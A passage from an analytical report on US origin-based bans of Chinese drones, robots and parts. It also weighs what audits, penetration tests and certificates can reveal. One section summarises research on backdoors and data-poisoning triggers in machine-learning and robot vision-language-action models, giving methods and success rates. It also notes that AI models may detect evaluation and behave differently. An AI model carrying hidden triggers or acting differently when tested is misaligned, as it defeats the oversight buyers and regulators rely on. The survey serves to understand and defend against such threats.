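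One commenter asked the FCC to list the Chinese chipmakers that Congress has barred from government purchases. The agency replied that it can't list companies without an outside finding.

The place-of-production listings for drones, routers and robots don't trigger the component rule either, and they would be very disruptive if they did. Sony makes a robot dog and also supplies image sensors for many phones and cameras. If making a robot abroad brought a company under the component rule, the FCC might have to reject an American phone because of its Sony camera sensor.

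Companies can still find the narrower rule hard to follow because, as *Covered List Roundup* points out, there is no central list of the subsidiaries and affiliates whose parts it covers. A small manufacturer might buy a chip without knowing that its maker is part of Huawei.

The FCC has proposed requiring applicants to submit hardware and software lists that give the country of origin of every logic-bearing part. The Chinese news report *美国首次动用新规，搭载海思芯片的设备被拦截* (赖, 2026) describes the American semiconductor industry's objection that such lists could reveal trade secrets and burden companies with complex supply chains. The industry would prefer to certify that it has a process for managing these risks. The objection about secrets is reasonable if the lists become public, but the FCC could keep them confidential. Certifying a process would leave the agency relying on the applicant's word, as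 it did with Odyssey.

### The first two devices blocked

On 22 October 2026, nine days after the component rule took effect, the FCC used it to block a dashboard camera and a wireless video transmitter. Both contained chips from HiSilicon. The Covered List names Huawei and so includes its subsidiary HiSilicon, as 赖 explains. Smalley (2026), in *FCC bans two devices with surveillance chips linked to Huawei*, reports that the FCC quoted HiSilicon's marketing, which describes the chips as "designed for the surveillance market" and advertises built-in face detection. FCC chairman Brendan Carr called the products potential spyware.

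The chips are marketed for cameras, which is why a company would put them in one. Many ordinary cameras detect faces to focus on them. The FCC reported nothing that the two devices had done, and neither the rule nor the decision depended on their behaviour. The FCC also didn't say how it learned about the chips. 赖 notes that the applicants may have disclosed them, or that officials may have recognized them in the interior photographs that companies must submit.

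Both methods would miss some cases. An honest applicant will disclose a chip only if it knows who made it, and a photograph helps only if the chip's marking is visible and genuine. The rule also applies only to new authorizations, so a similar dashcam that the FCC approved in September can stay on sale.

### Chinese parts and models in robots

Robots contain far more Chinese technology than the component rule can catch. China makes about nine-tenths of the world's rare-earth magnets, which most compact robot motors need. Morgan Stanley estimated in 2025 that the parts for a humanoid like Tesla's Optimus would cost about $46,000 with Chinese suppliers and $131,000 without them. This rough price estimate does not give China's share of motors, sensors or actuators, but it suggests that few makers could stay competitive without Chinese parts.

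The table applies the rule to a warehouse robot from an American factory. It assumes that a robot from the listed company would be ineligible for authorization.

| Part | Logic-bearing? | From a company on the list | From an unlisted Chinese company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare motor | No | Allowed | Allowed |
| Motor controller | Probably | Barred | Allowed |
| Digital camera or lidar | Yes | Barred | Allowed |
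| Plain battery cell | No | Allowed | Allowed |
| Battery management system | Probably | Barred | Allowed |
| AI model | No, because it is software | Allowed | Allowed |

It is uncertain whether the FCC's Covered List would apply to a Huawei robot. The list covers Huawei's telecommunications and video surveillance equipment, so the FCC would have to decide whether a robot with cameras is video surveillance equipment. It treated a dashcam as covered, so a robot that films a warehouse all day would probably count too.

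The last column matters most in practice, because most Chinese makers of robot parts are not on the list. The only current limit on using their parts in an American-built robot is the domestic end product test, which caps the cost of foreign components. A robot manufacturer could spend the whole allowance on controllers and sensors from Chinese companies and still sell the robot as domestic.

Neither rule covers AI models. The FCC considered covering software and firmware from listed companies but left them out, citing a lack of support in the comments and the difficulty of enforcement. The cost test doesn't catch open-weight models either, since they are usually free to download. In 2025 the American company Nvidia released Cosmos Reason, a model that helps robots reason about physical scenes. Nvidia built it by further training Qwen2.5-VL, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba.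 A Western robot that runs Cosmos Reason therefore uses a partly Chinese model from an American supplier.

Nvidia disclosed this, but a company that didn't might not be caught. Comparing a model's weights with those of public models can reveal a lightly modified copy, much as Iturbe's scans revealed OcuSync radios. But a company could instead train a new model on the Chinese model's answers, and the new weights may not resemble the old ones at all. Inspecting chips or checking invoices would not reveal unwanted behaviour left over from the Chinese model's training.

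### Whether evasion defeated the bans

The DJI lookalikes were not hard to find. The Verge was questioning DJI about SkyRover by July 2025, and DroneXL wrote about Fikaxo that September. DroneXL complains that the FCC then took ten months to act, which is slightly unfair because DJI's products were not on the Covered List for the first three. But after the December listing, the FCC took another 200 days to propose fines, even though the evidence was public. Odyssey's case moved much faster, with a letter five days after Iturbe's report, but it also started with an outsider's work. Enforcement that depends on one researcher's hobby will miss sellers who use a different radio.

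Meanwhile, sales continued, and in May 2026 Xtra announced the Muse 2 for American buyers. It looks a lot like the DJI Osmo Pocket 4, which DJI could not sell in the United States, according to PetaPixel's *Can't Buy a DJI Pocket 4?* (2026). The earlier lookalikes competed with DJI products that were still legal to sell, but if the Muse 2 really is a DJI camera, it gave buyers a product that the ban was supposed to keep out.

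The government responded by tightening its rules. The October 2025 order gave the FCC power to stop sales of products it had already approved, and in June 2026 it used that power against older equipment from Huawei, Hikvision and others. The July 2026 order requires online marketplaces to show the FCC's identification number for each device that needs one. The FCC (2026) says that its work with the marketplaces has removed more than 4 million unauthorized devices from sale, though it doesn't say how many came from restricted companies. The marketplaces don't have to check the numbers sellers supply, and a check wouldn't catch a lookalike with an older approval, because its number is genuine.

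Supporters of bans can also point out that an evaded ban may still shrink the banned company's market. DJI says the ban will cost it $1.56 billion in 2026, according to DroneXL. DJI makes this claim in a lawsuit, where a large loss helps its case, but a handful of obscure brands seem unlikely to replace the sales of the best-known name in drones. The loss should grow as DJI's approved models go out of date, which The Drone Girl's *FCC moves to revoke approvals for alleged DJI “Front Company” Odyssey Robot* (2026) predicts will happen within a few years. If the fear is that Beijing could ground or hijack a large fleet on the same day, a much smaller fleet would reduce that danger.

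However, the individual buyer may be worse off. Suppose, with invented numbers, that shops sold 1,000 drones a month before a complete ban, including 800 from DJI under its own name. After the ban they sell 500, including 100 DJI drones under other names. DJI's sales have fallen by almost 90%. But before the ban, a fire chief could avoid DJI by reading the label. Now a chief who picks a drone at random has a one-in-five chance of getting a DJI. The chief could look the brand up on Iturbe's list, but a typical buyer has never heard of the list.

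The bans have probably reduced the number of restricted devices that Americans buy, but they have not eliminated them. They have had less effect on parts, because the rule is new, covers only named companies and does not apply to older products. Their limited success against disguised products came from examining the products. Researchers compared radio signals and code and took drones apart, while reporters looked up a factory's address. A regulator enforcing an origin rule therefore needs many of the same skills as a laboratory that tests how a device behaves.

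## What audits, tests and certificates can show

A buyer can hire an examiner to find out how a robot behaves, and the methods differ mainly in how much of the machine the examiner gets to see. A certificate can be based on almost any of these methods, so a buyer should always ask what the examiner did.

### From the maker's word to the maker's code

The easiest evidence to produce is the maker's own declaration, such as Odyssey Robot's statement that its drone was American. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a security law for connected products, lets most makers assess their own products. Under the self-assessment procedure in cyberresilienceact.eu's *The CRA; Annexes I–VIII*, the maker declares "on its sole responsibility" that the product meets the requirements. The maker is then legally responsible for that claim and must keep technical documents that an inspector can demand later. But nobody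 outside the company has to examine the robot before it goes on sale.

In a process audit, an outsider checks how a company works, for example whether it records reported flaws and who may release an update. This can show that the company has good procedures and follows them, but such a company can still make a bad robot. The Chinese bus maker Yutong holds a certificate under UN R156, an international rule on how vehicle makers manage software updates, according to Nahverkehrspraxis' *Norway stages European ‘Cyberbus-Gate’*. Yutong could meet the rule's requirements and still be able to stop a bus with an update.

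*Lion Cage*, a presentation by the Norwegian security specialists Indstøy and Tjomsland, describes cybersecurity approval for modern vehicles as certifying a process "without testing of the result". That is slightly too strong, because a companion rule, UN R155, requires the authorities to test a sample of the security measures on a real vehicle.

An examiner can record where a device sends data, when and how much without the maker's help. Mayoral-Vilches used this method to find that the Unitree humanoid regularly sent messages to outside servers. Indstøy and Tjomsland's project collected data for two and a half years from Indstøy's own car, a Chinese NIO ES8. The car sent and received data even when it appeared to be off, and about 90% of the packets went to China.

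But strong encryption hid the contents of about 70% of the packets, so the team mostly knew where the data went but not what it was. The addresses they list include several time servers, which a car contacts to set its clock. A clock request also counts as much as a fragment of video in a packet count.

In penetration testing, testers open the case, copy the software off the chips, send malformed messages and try to take control. A successful attack is strong evidence of a vulnerability because another team can repeat it, but a failed one shows only that those testers did not find a way in with the time they had. OnDefend's audit of DJI's drones gave this weaker kind of reassurance.

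A reviewer with the source code can find problems that a robot's behaviour would never reveal. Reviewers of Huawei's base stations, for example, found outdated copies of OpenSSL. Source code review requires the maker's cooperation and a lot of skilled reading, and it reveals little about a learned model's weights.

The reviewer has to match the shipped software to the reviewed code, which Britain's Huawei centre struggled to do for years. For an AI model, a laboratory can do part of this check by comparing a digital fingerprint of the weights it tested with that of the file on a warehouse robot. It usually can't rebuild the weights from the training data, because training is expensive and rarely produces exactly the same numbers twice.

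Monitoring in use covers the robots customers own, with the software they run today. The owner, or a company working for the owner, keeps logs, watches the network and examines updates as they arrive. This can catch changes made after every other check, but it may detect a problem too late to prevent it, such as when all the robots stop at once.

### What Ruter found in a mine near Oslo

Ruter, the public transport company for Oslo and the surrounding area, has more than 100 Yutong buses. In the summer of 2025 it put two electric buses, a new Yutong and a three-year-old model from the Dutch maker VDL, in a mine at Sandvika. The rock blocked outside signals, so any radio signal the testers picked up had to come from the bus or from their own equipment. According to Bus-News, Indstøy, who works for the telecom company Telenor, and Tjomsland, of the University of South-Eastern Norway, supported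 the test.

They looked at two scenarios. In one, the maker stops the buses to sabotage traffic, or threatens to. In the other, the buses act as a moving surveillance network.

The maker could not remotely stop the VDL bus, because it had no remote software updates and its critical systems had no outside connection. The Yutong bus did take remote updates. Ruter's *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses* reports that Yutong had access to the control system for the battery and power supply over the mobile network, through a Romanian SIM card, so Yutong could "in theory" stop the bus or make it unusable. Experts also found flaws in a Chinese update platform that Yutong uses. They reported the flaws to the platform's operator, which has dealt with them.

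The surveillance result was milder, though Ruter first described it wrongly. In 2025 it said the cameras had no internet connection. Indstøy and Tjomsland's slides show that the interior cameras of both buses were online and connected to a partner company in Sweden, and that only the exterior cameras were isolated. Ruter now says in *How we work with preparedness and security* (2026) that the cameras send images over the internet, but only to the bus operators. This doesn't suggest spying, but a transport manager who relied on the 2025 summary would have wrongly believed that the cameras were offline.

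Yutong called remote control "technically impossible", according to Sustainable Bus' *Yutong responds to cybersecurity allegations*. It said that the communications unit has no physical connection to the steering, propulsion or brakes, and that updates affect only comfort, interface and diagnostic functions. Ruter agrees that nobody can drive the bus remotely. The dispute is about battery power, because a bus with a disabled battery won't move even if nobody can steer it remotely.

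Ruter's published account describes a route into the bus and doesn't report that anyone used it to stop a bus. Sending the isolated bus a harmful update would show whether the route could be used that way, but the testers might need Yutong's help to produce an update that the bus would accept.

The comparison between the two buses is weak evidence about Chinese buses in general. Nahverkehrspraxis, a German transport magazine, complained that Ruter had chosen an old European bus with no comparable online functions. The criticism is fair because the buses differed in age as well as origin, and a new European bus might have given the same result as the Yutong. Sustainable Bus notes that the new Mercedes eIntouro also takes remote updates. In its 2026 account, Ruter accepts that the finding was about connected technology, not the buses' origin.

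The test could not reveal Yutong's intentions either. Norway's transport ministry (Samferdselsdepartementet) addresses them in a consultation paper, *Forslag til endring i forskrift om utslippskrav til kjøretøy ved offentlig anskaffelse* (2026), which cites the security service's threat assessment that a direct Chinese cyberattack on China's own vehicle brands is unlikely. That judgement comes from intelligence work and could not have come from examining a bus.

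Even so, Ruter has acted on the test's results. It is putting stricter security requirements into its tenders, developing firewalls that keep control local, and monitoring and delaying updates before they reach the buses. The delay is less useful than it could be because the update process is encrypted and the operator can't inspect it (Breivik and Tjomsland, 2026, in *ITS Norway mener*). Ruter could still let one bus install an update and check that it runs before allowing the rest to follow.

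Breivik and Tjomsland say the test never showed that removing a bus's SIM card would cut it off immediately. Bus-News had reported that Ruter could do this, and Yutong had told customers much the same. The testers had only suggested isolating the whole communications module. Signals could also arrive by Wi-Fi, Bluetooth or satellite, or through a second SIM built into a chip. Tjomsland expected to test the idea in the autumn of 2026.

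RSIS (2026) reports the Singapore government's assurance that authorized staff must update its public buses' software on site through a wired connection. If that holds for every computer on the bus, it prevents the remote updates that worried Ruter, though security fixes will probably arrive more slowly.

### Rules for connected robots in December 2026

No single scheme checks everything a buyer of a connected robot might care about, and the most important European rules have not taken full effect.

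| Scheme | Who assesses the robot | What it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Usually the maker | Security | Reporting duties in force, the rest from 11 December 2027 |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Usually the maker, but an outside body for some machine learning | Physical safety, including attacks that could injure people | Applies from 20 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act | Depends on the product's own safety law | Safety and security of "high-risk" AI | Duties for AI built into products from 2 August 2028 |
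| US Cyber Trust Mark | An accredited laboratory and a label administrator | Security of consumer wireless devices | Voluntary, and its lead administrator has withdrawn |
| International robot safety standards | The maker, or a certifier it hires | Mostly physical safety | Available for wheeled robots, unfinished for humanoids |

The Cyber Resilience Act comes closest to the worries behind the American robot ban. It requires makers to:

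- sell products without known exploitable flaws and with secure default settings;
- protect them from unauthorized access;
- collect only the data that the product needs;
- list the software components and supply free security updates.

Unitree's shared Bluetooth keys would be hard to reconcile with these requirements, and so would the standard password on its robot dog.

The Act is less demanding about who checks a product. According to the official text on EUR-Lex, makers can assess ordinary products themselves, while some "important" products need assessment by an outside body. The important products include routers, operating systems and home security cameras, but robots are not listed by name. The maker of a warehouse robot would therefore normally assess its own product, as would the maker of a robot vacuum that films bedrooms, unless it sells the vacuum as a security device.

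When an outside body examines a product, it studies the documents and tests samples of critical parts. Under the Act, a seller who puts its own name on somebody else's product takes on the manufacturer's duties, including responsibility for fixing flaws. This should make relabelled cameras easier to deal with.

Since 11 September 2026, the EU has required makers to give the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in a product, or of a severe security incident (Jones Day, *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, 2026). China's two-day rule covers newly discovered flaws that nobody has exploited yet. European officials would therefore learn less that could help their own hackers, though a flaw under attack is still sensitive until the maker fixes it.

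The technical standards for the EU's Cyber Resilience Act are arriving late. They would define "secure" in concrete terms for makers, and a product that follows them is presumed to meet the legal requirements they cover. cyberresilienceact.eu's *The Commission's Draft Amendment Pushes the CRA's 2026 Harmonised-Standard Deadlines Back* (2026) reports a proposed two-month delay to the standards due in 2026. The timeline in the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* gives 30 October 2027 as the expected date for more standards, six weeks before makers have to comply with the whole law.

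An EU regulation on radio equipment has required basic network and privacy protection for robots with Wi-Fi since August 2025. According to CAICT's *EU*, the Cyber Resilience Act will replace it in December 2027.

The Machinery Regulation aims to prevent injuries, so it requires control systems to resist foreseeable malicious interference that could create a hazard. This covers an attack that could drive the warehouse robot into a worker, but not one that only copies the floor plan. An outside body must assess machinery in which "self-evolving" machine learning performs a safety function, such as detecting people. Makers normally deploy models that stop learning before the robot goes on sale, and it is debatable whether "self-evolving" covers them. The older Machinery Directive applies until January.

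The AI Act would add accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity requirements for AI that serves as a safety component and already needs an outside assessment under product law. Amendments that took effect in July 2026 postponed these duties to August 2028 for AI inside regulated products (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). National Law Review lists machinery among these products. But legislators also argued over whether to leave AI in machinery to the Machinery Regulation, so a robot maker needs to check which law sets the detailed requirements.

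The FCC's Cyber Trust Mark is a voluntary label for consumer wireless products, with a code that shoppers can scan for security information. It could in principle cover robot vacuums but not industrial warehouse robots. Applicants must have their products tested by an accredited laboratory, which the European Act does not require of most makers. The programme has stalled, and its lead administrator, UL Solutions, withdrew in December 2025 after the FCC began investigating the company's ties to China. It is unclear whether any labelled product has gone on sale.

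Robot safety standards are older and better tested. ISO 3691-4, the international standard for driverless industrial trucks, covers a warehouse robot's brakes, speed and detection of people. ISO 10218, for industrial robots, gained cybersecurity requirements in its 2025 revision, but they cover only threats to safety. Neither standard would stop a maker from collecting maps of customers' buildings.

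Existing robot safety standards don't fit humanoids well, because engineers usually make a machine safe by cutting its power. A wheeled robot then stops, but a two-legged robot falls over, possibly onto the person who pressed the emergency button. An international standard for robots that must actively keep their balance, ISO 25785-1, was still a working draft in 2025.

### What 3,000 clean trials prove

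Safety tests can support a numerical claim about accidents. Suppose a laboratory steps a dummy into the warehouse robot's path 3,000 times, and the robot stops every time. If the robot's true failure rate is p per encounter, the chance that it stops n times in a row is (1 − p)^n. For a rate of 1 in 1,000 and 3,000 encounters, this is about 5%. If the true rate were 1 in 1,000 or higher, the laboratory would get this result at most about one time in 20, so statisticians say that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 "with 95% confidence".

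In general, n clean trials support a failure rate p below about 3/n. This bound comes from solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p, so np is about 3.

If a robot completes 3,000 trials without a failure, a laboratory can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 1 in 1,000. In a busy warehouse where robots meet people 5,000 times a day, a rate of 1 in 1,000 would mean about five failures a day. To support a rate below one in a million, the laboratory would need 3 million trials without a failure. A single failure in the original 3,000 would raise the limit to about 1 in 630, so a laboratory that left out one failed run would mislead its customers.

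This is why engineers rarely establish safety by trials alone. Under the usual standards, a function such as detecting people should fail dangerously less than about once in a million hours. One robot would have to run continuously for 342 years without such a failure to support that figure. Makers instead calculate the rate from data on the parts, and add backups so that one broken sensor can't cause an accident.

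The 3/n rule also assumes that the trials resemble the encounters the robot will have at work. Suppose 2% of encounters happen in a dim aisle where the robot can't see people, but the laboratory tested only under bright lights. The robot then fails in at least 2% of all encounters, 20 times the limit the laboratory reported. The laboratory can avoid this error by finding out what conditions the warehouse has and testing in a fair sample of them.

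Fair sampling doesn't measure the risk from an attacker, who looks for the one condition in which the robot fails and then creates it. Unitree's Bluetooth flaw let anyone who knew the built-in keys take over one robot after another. A tester could have connected 3,000 ordinary phones to a robot, seen no takeovers, and concluded that the rate was below 1 in 1,000 connections, which would have been correct for ordinary owners but not for an attacker with the keys.

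In security testing, the number of attempts matters less than who made them and what they tried. Six weeks of testing by skilled people with the source code is much better evidence than a million random messages, though it still doesn't produce a failure rate.

Two teams working separately can estimate how many flaws they both missed. Suppose one finds 20 flaws and the other finds 15, with 10 on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's flaws, so its 15 are perhaps half of the total, which would be 30. Together the teams found 25, so about five would remain undiscovered. The estimate assumes that all flaws are equally easy to find, which would not be true of a carefully hidden backdoor.

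The same arithmetic weakens a common defence of restricted companies, that nobody has ever caught them helping their government sabotage a customer. Even if each year were an independent trial, ten years without a known case would support only the claim that the chance of sabotage in a given year is below about 26%. The years are not independent, because a government chooses when to order sabotage.

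### The case for judging makers by their conduct

The strongest reason to judge makers by what they do is that the same rules can apply to all of them. A security requirement covers a robot from Ohio as well as one from Hangzhou. The outdated routers that Volt Typhoon hijacked came from Cisco and Netgear, both American companies. The Cyber Resilience Act requires makers of any nationality to tell buyers when security support will end and to supply free fixes until then. Owners who knew that date could at least have planned to replace their routers.

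Tests are also good at finding ordinary flaws, such as shared keys, default passwords and unencrypted updates. Fixing these flaws protects owners against criminals and foreign hackers. A government that wants access then has to recruit the maker or find a subtler flaw, and both are harder.

A maker can also act on a specific finding. The operator of the update platform behind Yutong's buses could repair the platform's flaws because testers described them. A company told only that its robots count as foreign can move a factory, but that doesn't change the keys and passwords. A specific finding is also easier to challenge. Yutong could ask another laboratory to check whether an update can reach the battery controls, but DJI can't rerun the analysis in a classified annex.

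Rules about conduct can also reward improvement. A maker that fixes its robot can pass the next test, but an origin-based ban still excludes a Chinese company that does the same. If better engineering cannot get a company back into a market, the ban gives it no commercial reason to improve its security, although other customers still might. In Russell Hardin's terms, a test that the maker can pass gives it an interest in taking its customers' interests seriously.

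This incentive works only if passing is difficult and buyers can see the results. The Cyber Resilience Act is weak on both points. It lets most makers assess themselves, and when an outside body examines a product, it can release its evaluation report only with the maker's agreement. Two robots could carry the same CE mark, the EU's sign of compliance, even if one was excellent and the other barely passed. Ruter handled its test better, despite the faults in the comparison. It named the bus and described how its systems could be accessed, so other operators could check their own fleets and Yutong had to answer in public.

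## What testing misses: later updates, hidden triggers and untrustworthy testers

Ruter's findings describe the software that one Yutong bus was running in the summer of 2025. Yutong can update that software, so the findings may already be out of date. The case for testing holds only if the device has not changed since the test, the test can reveal the harm the buyer fears, and the tester is competent and independent. Any of these conditions can fail, and an origin-based ban often has the same weakness.

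### Software that changes after the test

A laboratory could test the warehouse robot for six weeks and find nothing wrong. But if the maker releases an update on the day the certificate arrives, the certificate will soon describe a version that no customer is running. The testing still has some value, because it shows how careful the maker's engineers are and most updates are harmless. But it can't rule out a harmful update that a government orders later.

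One partial remedy is for the maker to sign each update with a secret key, so that the robot refuses any file without a valid signature. This stops a stranger on the network from substituting another file, but a signature shows only who sent the update, not whether it is safe. In 2020 as many as 18,000 customers of SolarWinds, a Texas company that makes network management software, installed an update containing a backdoor that Russian intelligence had planted. The update had a valid signature because the hackers had broken into the system where SolarWinds built its software and added the backdoor before the company signed the update.

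The maker can also record a fingerprint of every update in a public log that nobody can edit without being detected, as Google does for its Pixel phones. If robots reject any update missing from the log, the maker can't secretly send a special version to one warehouse. The maker could still put a harmful function in the version that everybody gets and have it act in only one building. The log contains only fingerprints, so somebody has to obtain the updates and examine them.

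Customers can protect themselves by choosing when to install updates. The warehouse manager could try each update on one robot for two weeks before installing it on the other 99. This would catch an update that breaks robots immediately, but not a function that activates after three weeks. Meanwhile, the other 99 robots keep any flaw the update fixes, and attackers can find that flaw by comparing the old and new versions.

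Some changes also bypass the customer's settings. The faulty CrowdStrike file that crashed millions of Windows computers in July 2024 reached customers who had chosen to stay a version behind, because CrowdStrike treated the file as threat data, not a new version of its program. Similarly, a robot maker could change a fleet's behavior through its cloud service without sending the robots an update.

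The remaining option is to test again. The FCC has proposed that makers renew their certification for the Cyber Trust Mark label every three years. According to *FCC weighs three-year security renewals for Cyber Trust Mark products* (2026), an advisory committee recommended five years to spare manufacturers the burden, but FCC staff feared this would leave consumers with outdated protection. A maker that updates its product monthly would release about 36 versions between renewals on a three-year cycle and 60 on a five-year cycle. The FCC is also considering more frequent checks of baby monitors, home security cameras and children's products after they go on sale.

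A laboratory with the source code could reduce the work of frequent retesting by examining only what changed. This works less well for a robot's AI model, because retraining can alter almost every weight, and a reviewer can't read those changes the way they would read a few edited lines of code.

An origin-based ban partly solves the update problem by limiting who can send updates. The connected-vehicle rule does this fairly directly because it is based on who controls the supplier, but the robot listing would let a Chinese parent company update robots made at its Ohio factory. Neither kind of rule would have stopped the SolarWinds update, which came from an American company. A company's origin can also change, as the plan to hand iRobot to Picea showed.

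### Thompson's compiler

A reviewer who reads all of a robot's source code can still miss a backdoor. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, explained why in the lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984). Computers don't run source code directly. A program called a compiler first translates it into a binary, and the compiler is itself a binary that an earlier compiler produced. Thompson's trick had three steps:

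1. He altered a compiler so that it recognized the source code of the Unix login program and added a secret password to the binary.
2. Anyone reading the compiler's source code would have noticed this, so he made the compiler recognize its own source code too. Whenever it built a new compiler, it inserted both alterations.
3. He built this compiler and then deleted the alterations from its source code.

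The source code of the login program and the compiler now looked clean, yet every new compiler built with the altered one contained the same trick. Thompson concluded, "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." The SolarWinds hackers used a simpler method. Their malware replaced a source file with an altered one while the software was being built and then restored the original, so a reviewer of the company's stored code would have found nothing.

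The best answer to Thompson is a method that David A. Wheeler called "diverse double-compiling". A tester builds the suspect compiler's source code with an unrelated compiler, then uses the result to build the same source code again. If the suspect compiler has no hidden trick, the final binary should match it exactly. A hidden trick would produce a difference unless the unrelated compiler contained the same trick. The method requires a build process that gives the same output every time, which Huawei lacked for years.

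A ban on foreign robots does little about this problem, because American and Chinese factories use many of the same compilers and free software, which people all over the world contribute to. In 2024 Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, noticed that logins on a test machine were about half a second slow and traced the delay to a backdoor in xz Utils, a free compression program that many Linux systems include. Someone using the name Jia Tan had helped with the program for more than two years before planting the backdoor. Part of it was in the packaged release but not in the public source code.

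### Backdoors that no feasible test can find

The xz backdoor ran only commands signed with its creator's secret key, so sending the program random commands could not have triggered it. Goldwasser and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that a dishonest trainer can hide a similar backdoor in a learned model. In their example, a company trains a model for a client. The model performs as promised, but the company keeps a key that lets it get the output it wants from any input by altering that input slightly. Such a change to a warehouse robot's camera image might make the model output "clear aisle" instead of "person ahead".

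"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" describes a way to hide a trigger in any model. The trainer adds a check for a digital signature, which only the holder of a secret key can produce. If the input carries a valid signature, the model gives the answer the trainer wants. Otherwise it behaves exactly like a model without the check. A tester who can only submit inputs and see outputs would have to forge a signature to find any difference. Much of the security of online banking depends on the assumption that nobody can do this in a reasonable time, so a million more trials wouldn't help.

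A tester who has the weights might notice the extra machinery. The paper's other method hides the backdoor even from that tester, but only in certain models that learn from "random features". The trainer of such a model first draws a large set of random numbers that determine how the model represents its inputs, and the model then learns how to combine those representations. A dishonest trainer can plant a backdoor by drawing the numbers from a slightly different distribution. Even a tester with the weights and the training data can't feasibly distinguish the resulting model from an honestly trained one, provided that certain mathematical problems used in cryptography are as hard as experts believe.

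The paper concludes that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, "detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible". That is a fair summary of a worst case, but it doesn't settle whether backdoors in robots can be detected, because the stronger result covers random-feature models and most robots use large networks trained in other ways. The proof also shows only that a dishonest trainer could plant such a backdoor, not that any trainer has. Still, a laboratory can't assume that larger and messier networks will be easier to search for backdoors.

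A buyer may be able to disable a trigger without finding it. Goldwasser and colleagues also describe a defence that adds random noise to the model's inputs, which can mask a small hidden change. It works only if the noise is larger than the change, and too much noise would impair the robot's vision. A buyer could also supply the random numbers used in training and repeat the training to check that the trainer used them, but this would be expensive for a large model.

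### Triggers in robot models

Experiments on robots have used cruder backdoors than those in the proof. They usually target a vision-language-action model, which takes camera images and a written instruction such as "pick up the carrot" and outputs movements. Researchers train the model so that a trigger, such as a particular object or word, causes bad behaviour. Many of the tests use LIBERO, a collection of simulated tasks for a robot arm.

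*AttackVLA* (2025) compared several of these attacks. One designed only to make the robot fail succeeded nearly 100% of the time in simulation on every model tested. Three versions of another attack had average success rates between 88% and 95%, and the version triggered only by words succeeded most often. The models performed normally when the trigger was absent.

The near-100% figure may overstate the trigger's effect, as *AttackVLA* points out, because a clumsy robot would sometimes fail without any trigger. *SilentDrift* (2026) therefore measures how far the trigger reduces the robot's usual success rate. If a robot normally completes 90% of its tasks but only 9% when the trigger is present, the attack counts as 90% successful. The attackers in *SilentDrift* tampered with just one demonstration per task, or 2% of the training data.

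Newer attacks make the robot carry out a task the attacker chose. In *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (2026), the trigger redirects the robot to a different, multi-step task. With 1% of the training data poisoned, the OpenVLA-OFT model completed the attacker's task 86.4% of the time when the trigger was present, in one set of LIBERO tasks. Without the trigger, it completed its proper task 95.2% of the time, so a buyer who tried only ordinary tasks would see a robot that usually succeeds.

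*TrapVLA* (2026) describes triggers that make a robot fail in a chosen way, for example by gripping an object slightly off-centre. The attack worked both in simulation and on real robots, and largely preserved the robots' normal performance. A warehouse manager whose robot occasionally dropped a box would probably suspect poor calibration rather than sabotage.

The attacker in the experiment behind the 1% figure in *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* also controlled how the model was trained, so the result doesn't show that anyone who supplies 1% of a robot maker's data could take over its robots. The attack in *SilentDrift* is closer to the threat from a data supplier because it relies on tampered data and doesn't need access to the model's inner workings. These experiments mostly involved robot arms doing short tasks, and there seem to be no public reports of such a trigger in a commercial robot.

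Monitoring may catch some triggers that testing misses. *TMT* (2026) describes a detector that looks for active triggers while the robot works, including during tasks new to the detector. In one demonstration with a real robot, the trigger is an eggplant, and the instruction to put a carrot in a pot stays the same. But a detector's success against known attacks is weak evidence that it would catch a trigger designed to fool it. A simpler protection is a separate safety system that stops the robot when it is near people, whatever its AI model does. This would prevent many injuries, though the robot could still drop boxes or go to the wrong shelf.

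A ban on foreign robots can also miss hidden triggers, since they can enter through any maker's suppliers or training data. An Ohio company might start from a downloaded Chinese model, buy demonstrations from a contractor or hire another firm to train the model. The robot listing doesn't require anyone to check those suppliers. However, the proof strengthens one argument for considering origin, because if a test can't find a backdoor, the trainer's identity may be the best evidence available. The robot listing's 65% threshold for component costs can't reveal who trained the model.

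### Volkswagen's test mode

Sometimes the harmful behaviour is easy to measure, but the product hides it during the test. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognized an official emissions test from signals such as the steering wheel's position, the car's speed and the air pressure. The software turned the pollution controls fully on during the test and reduced them on the road, where some cars emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides. The company admitted in 2015 that about 11 million cars worldwide had such software.

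Volkswagen was a famous company from an allied country, and it cheated on emissions tests for commercial reasons. A robot maker could cheat in a similar way, because a robot in a laboratory may be on an unfamiliar network and away from the rest of its fleet, which could allow it to recognize a test. Recent AI models also often detect that they may be under evaluation, and might behave differently as a result.

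The best reply is that a different kind of test exposed Volkswagen. Researchers at West Virginia University put portable instruments in diesel cars and drove them on ordinary roads. Their results, released in 2014, showed that two Volkswagens emitted many times the legal limit, while a BMW mostly stayed within it. Volkswagen offered a recall that did little to fix the problem and admitted cheating only after regulators threatened to withhold approval for its 2016 models.

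Testers could learn from this by buying robots anonymously, as OnDefend did with DJI's consumer drones, and examining them in working warehouses without warning the maker. But the road test succeeded because the cars polluted on every drive, whereas a robot waiting for a secret command would behave as well in a warehouse as in a laboratory.

A place-of-production rule would have been a poor substitute for the road test. It would have excluded the BMW if it came from a German factory and allowed the Passat diesels that Volkswagen built in Tennessee, provided they had enough American parts. American companies have faced similar accusations. In December 2023 Cummins, an engine maker based in Indiana, agreed to pay $1.675 billion, without admitting wrongdoing, to settle claims that it had put emissions-cheating devices in engines for Ram pickup trucks.

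### Which laboratories the FCC accepts

A buyer who can't repeat a test has to trust whoever ran it. The FCC relies on outside laboratories to test devices before it authorizes them. These labs mainly check radio power, frequencies and interference, so they would not normally look for a backdoor.

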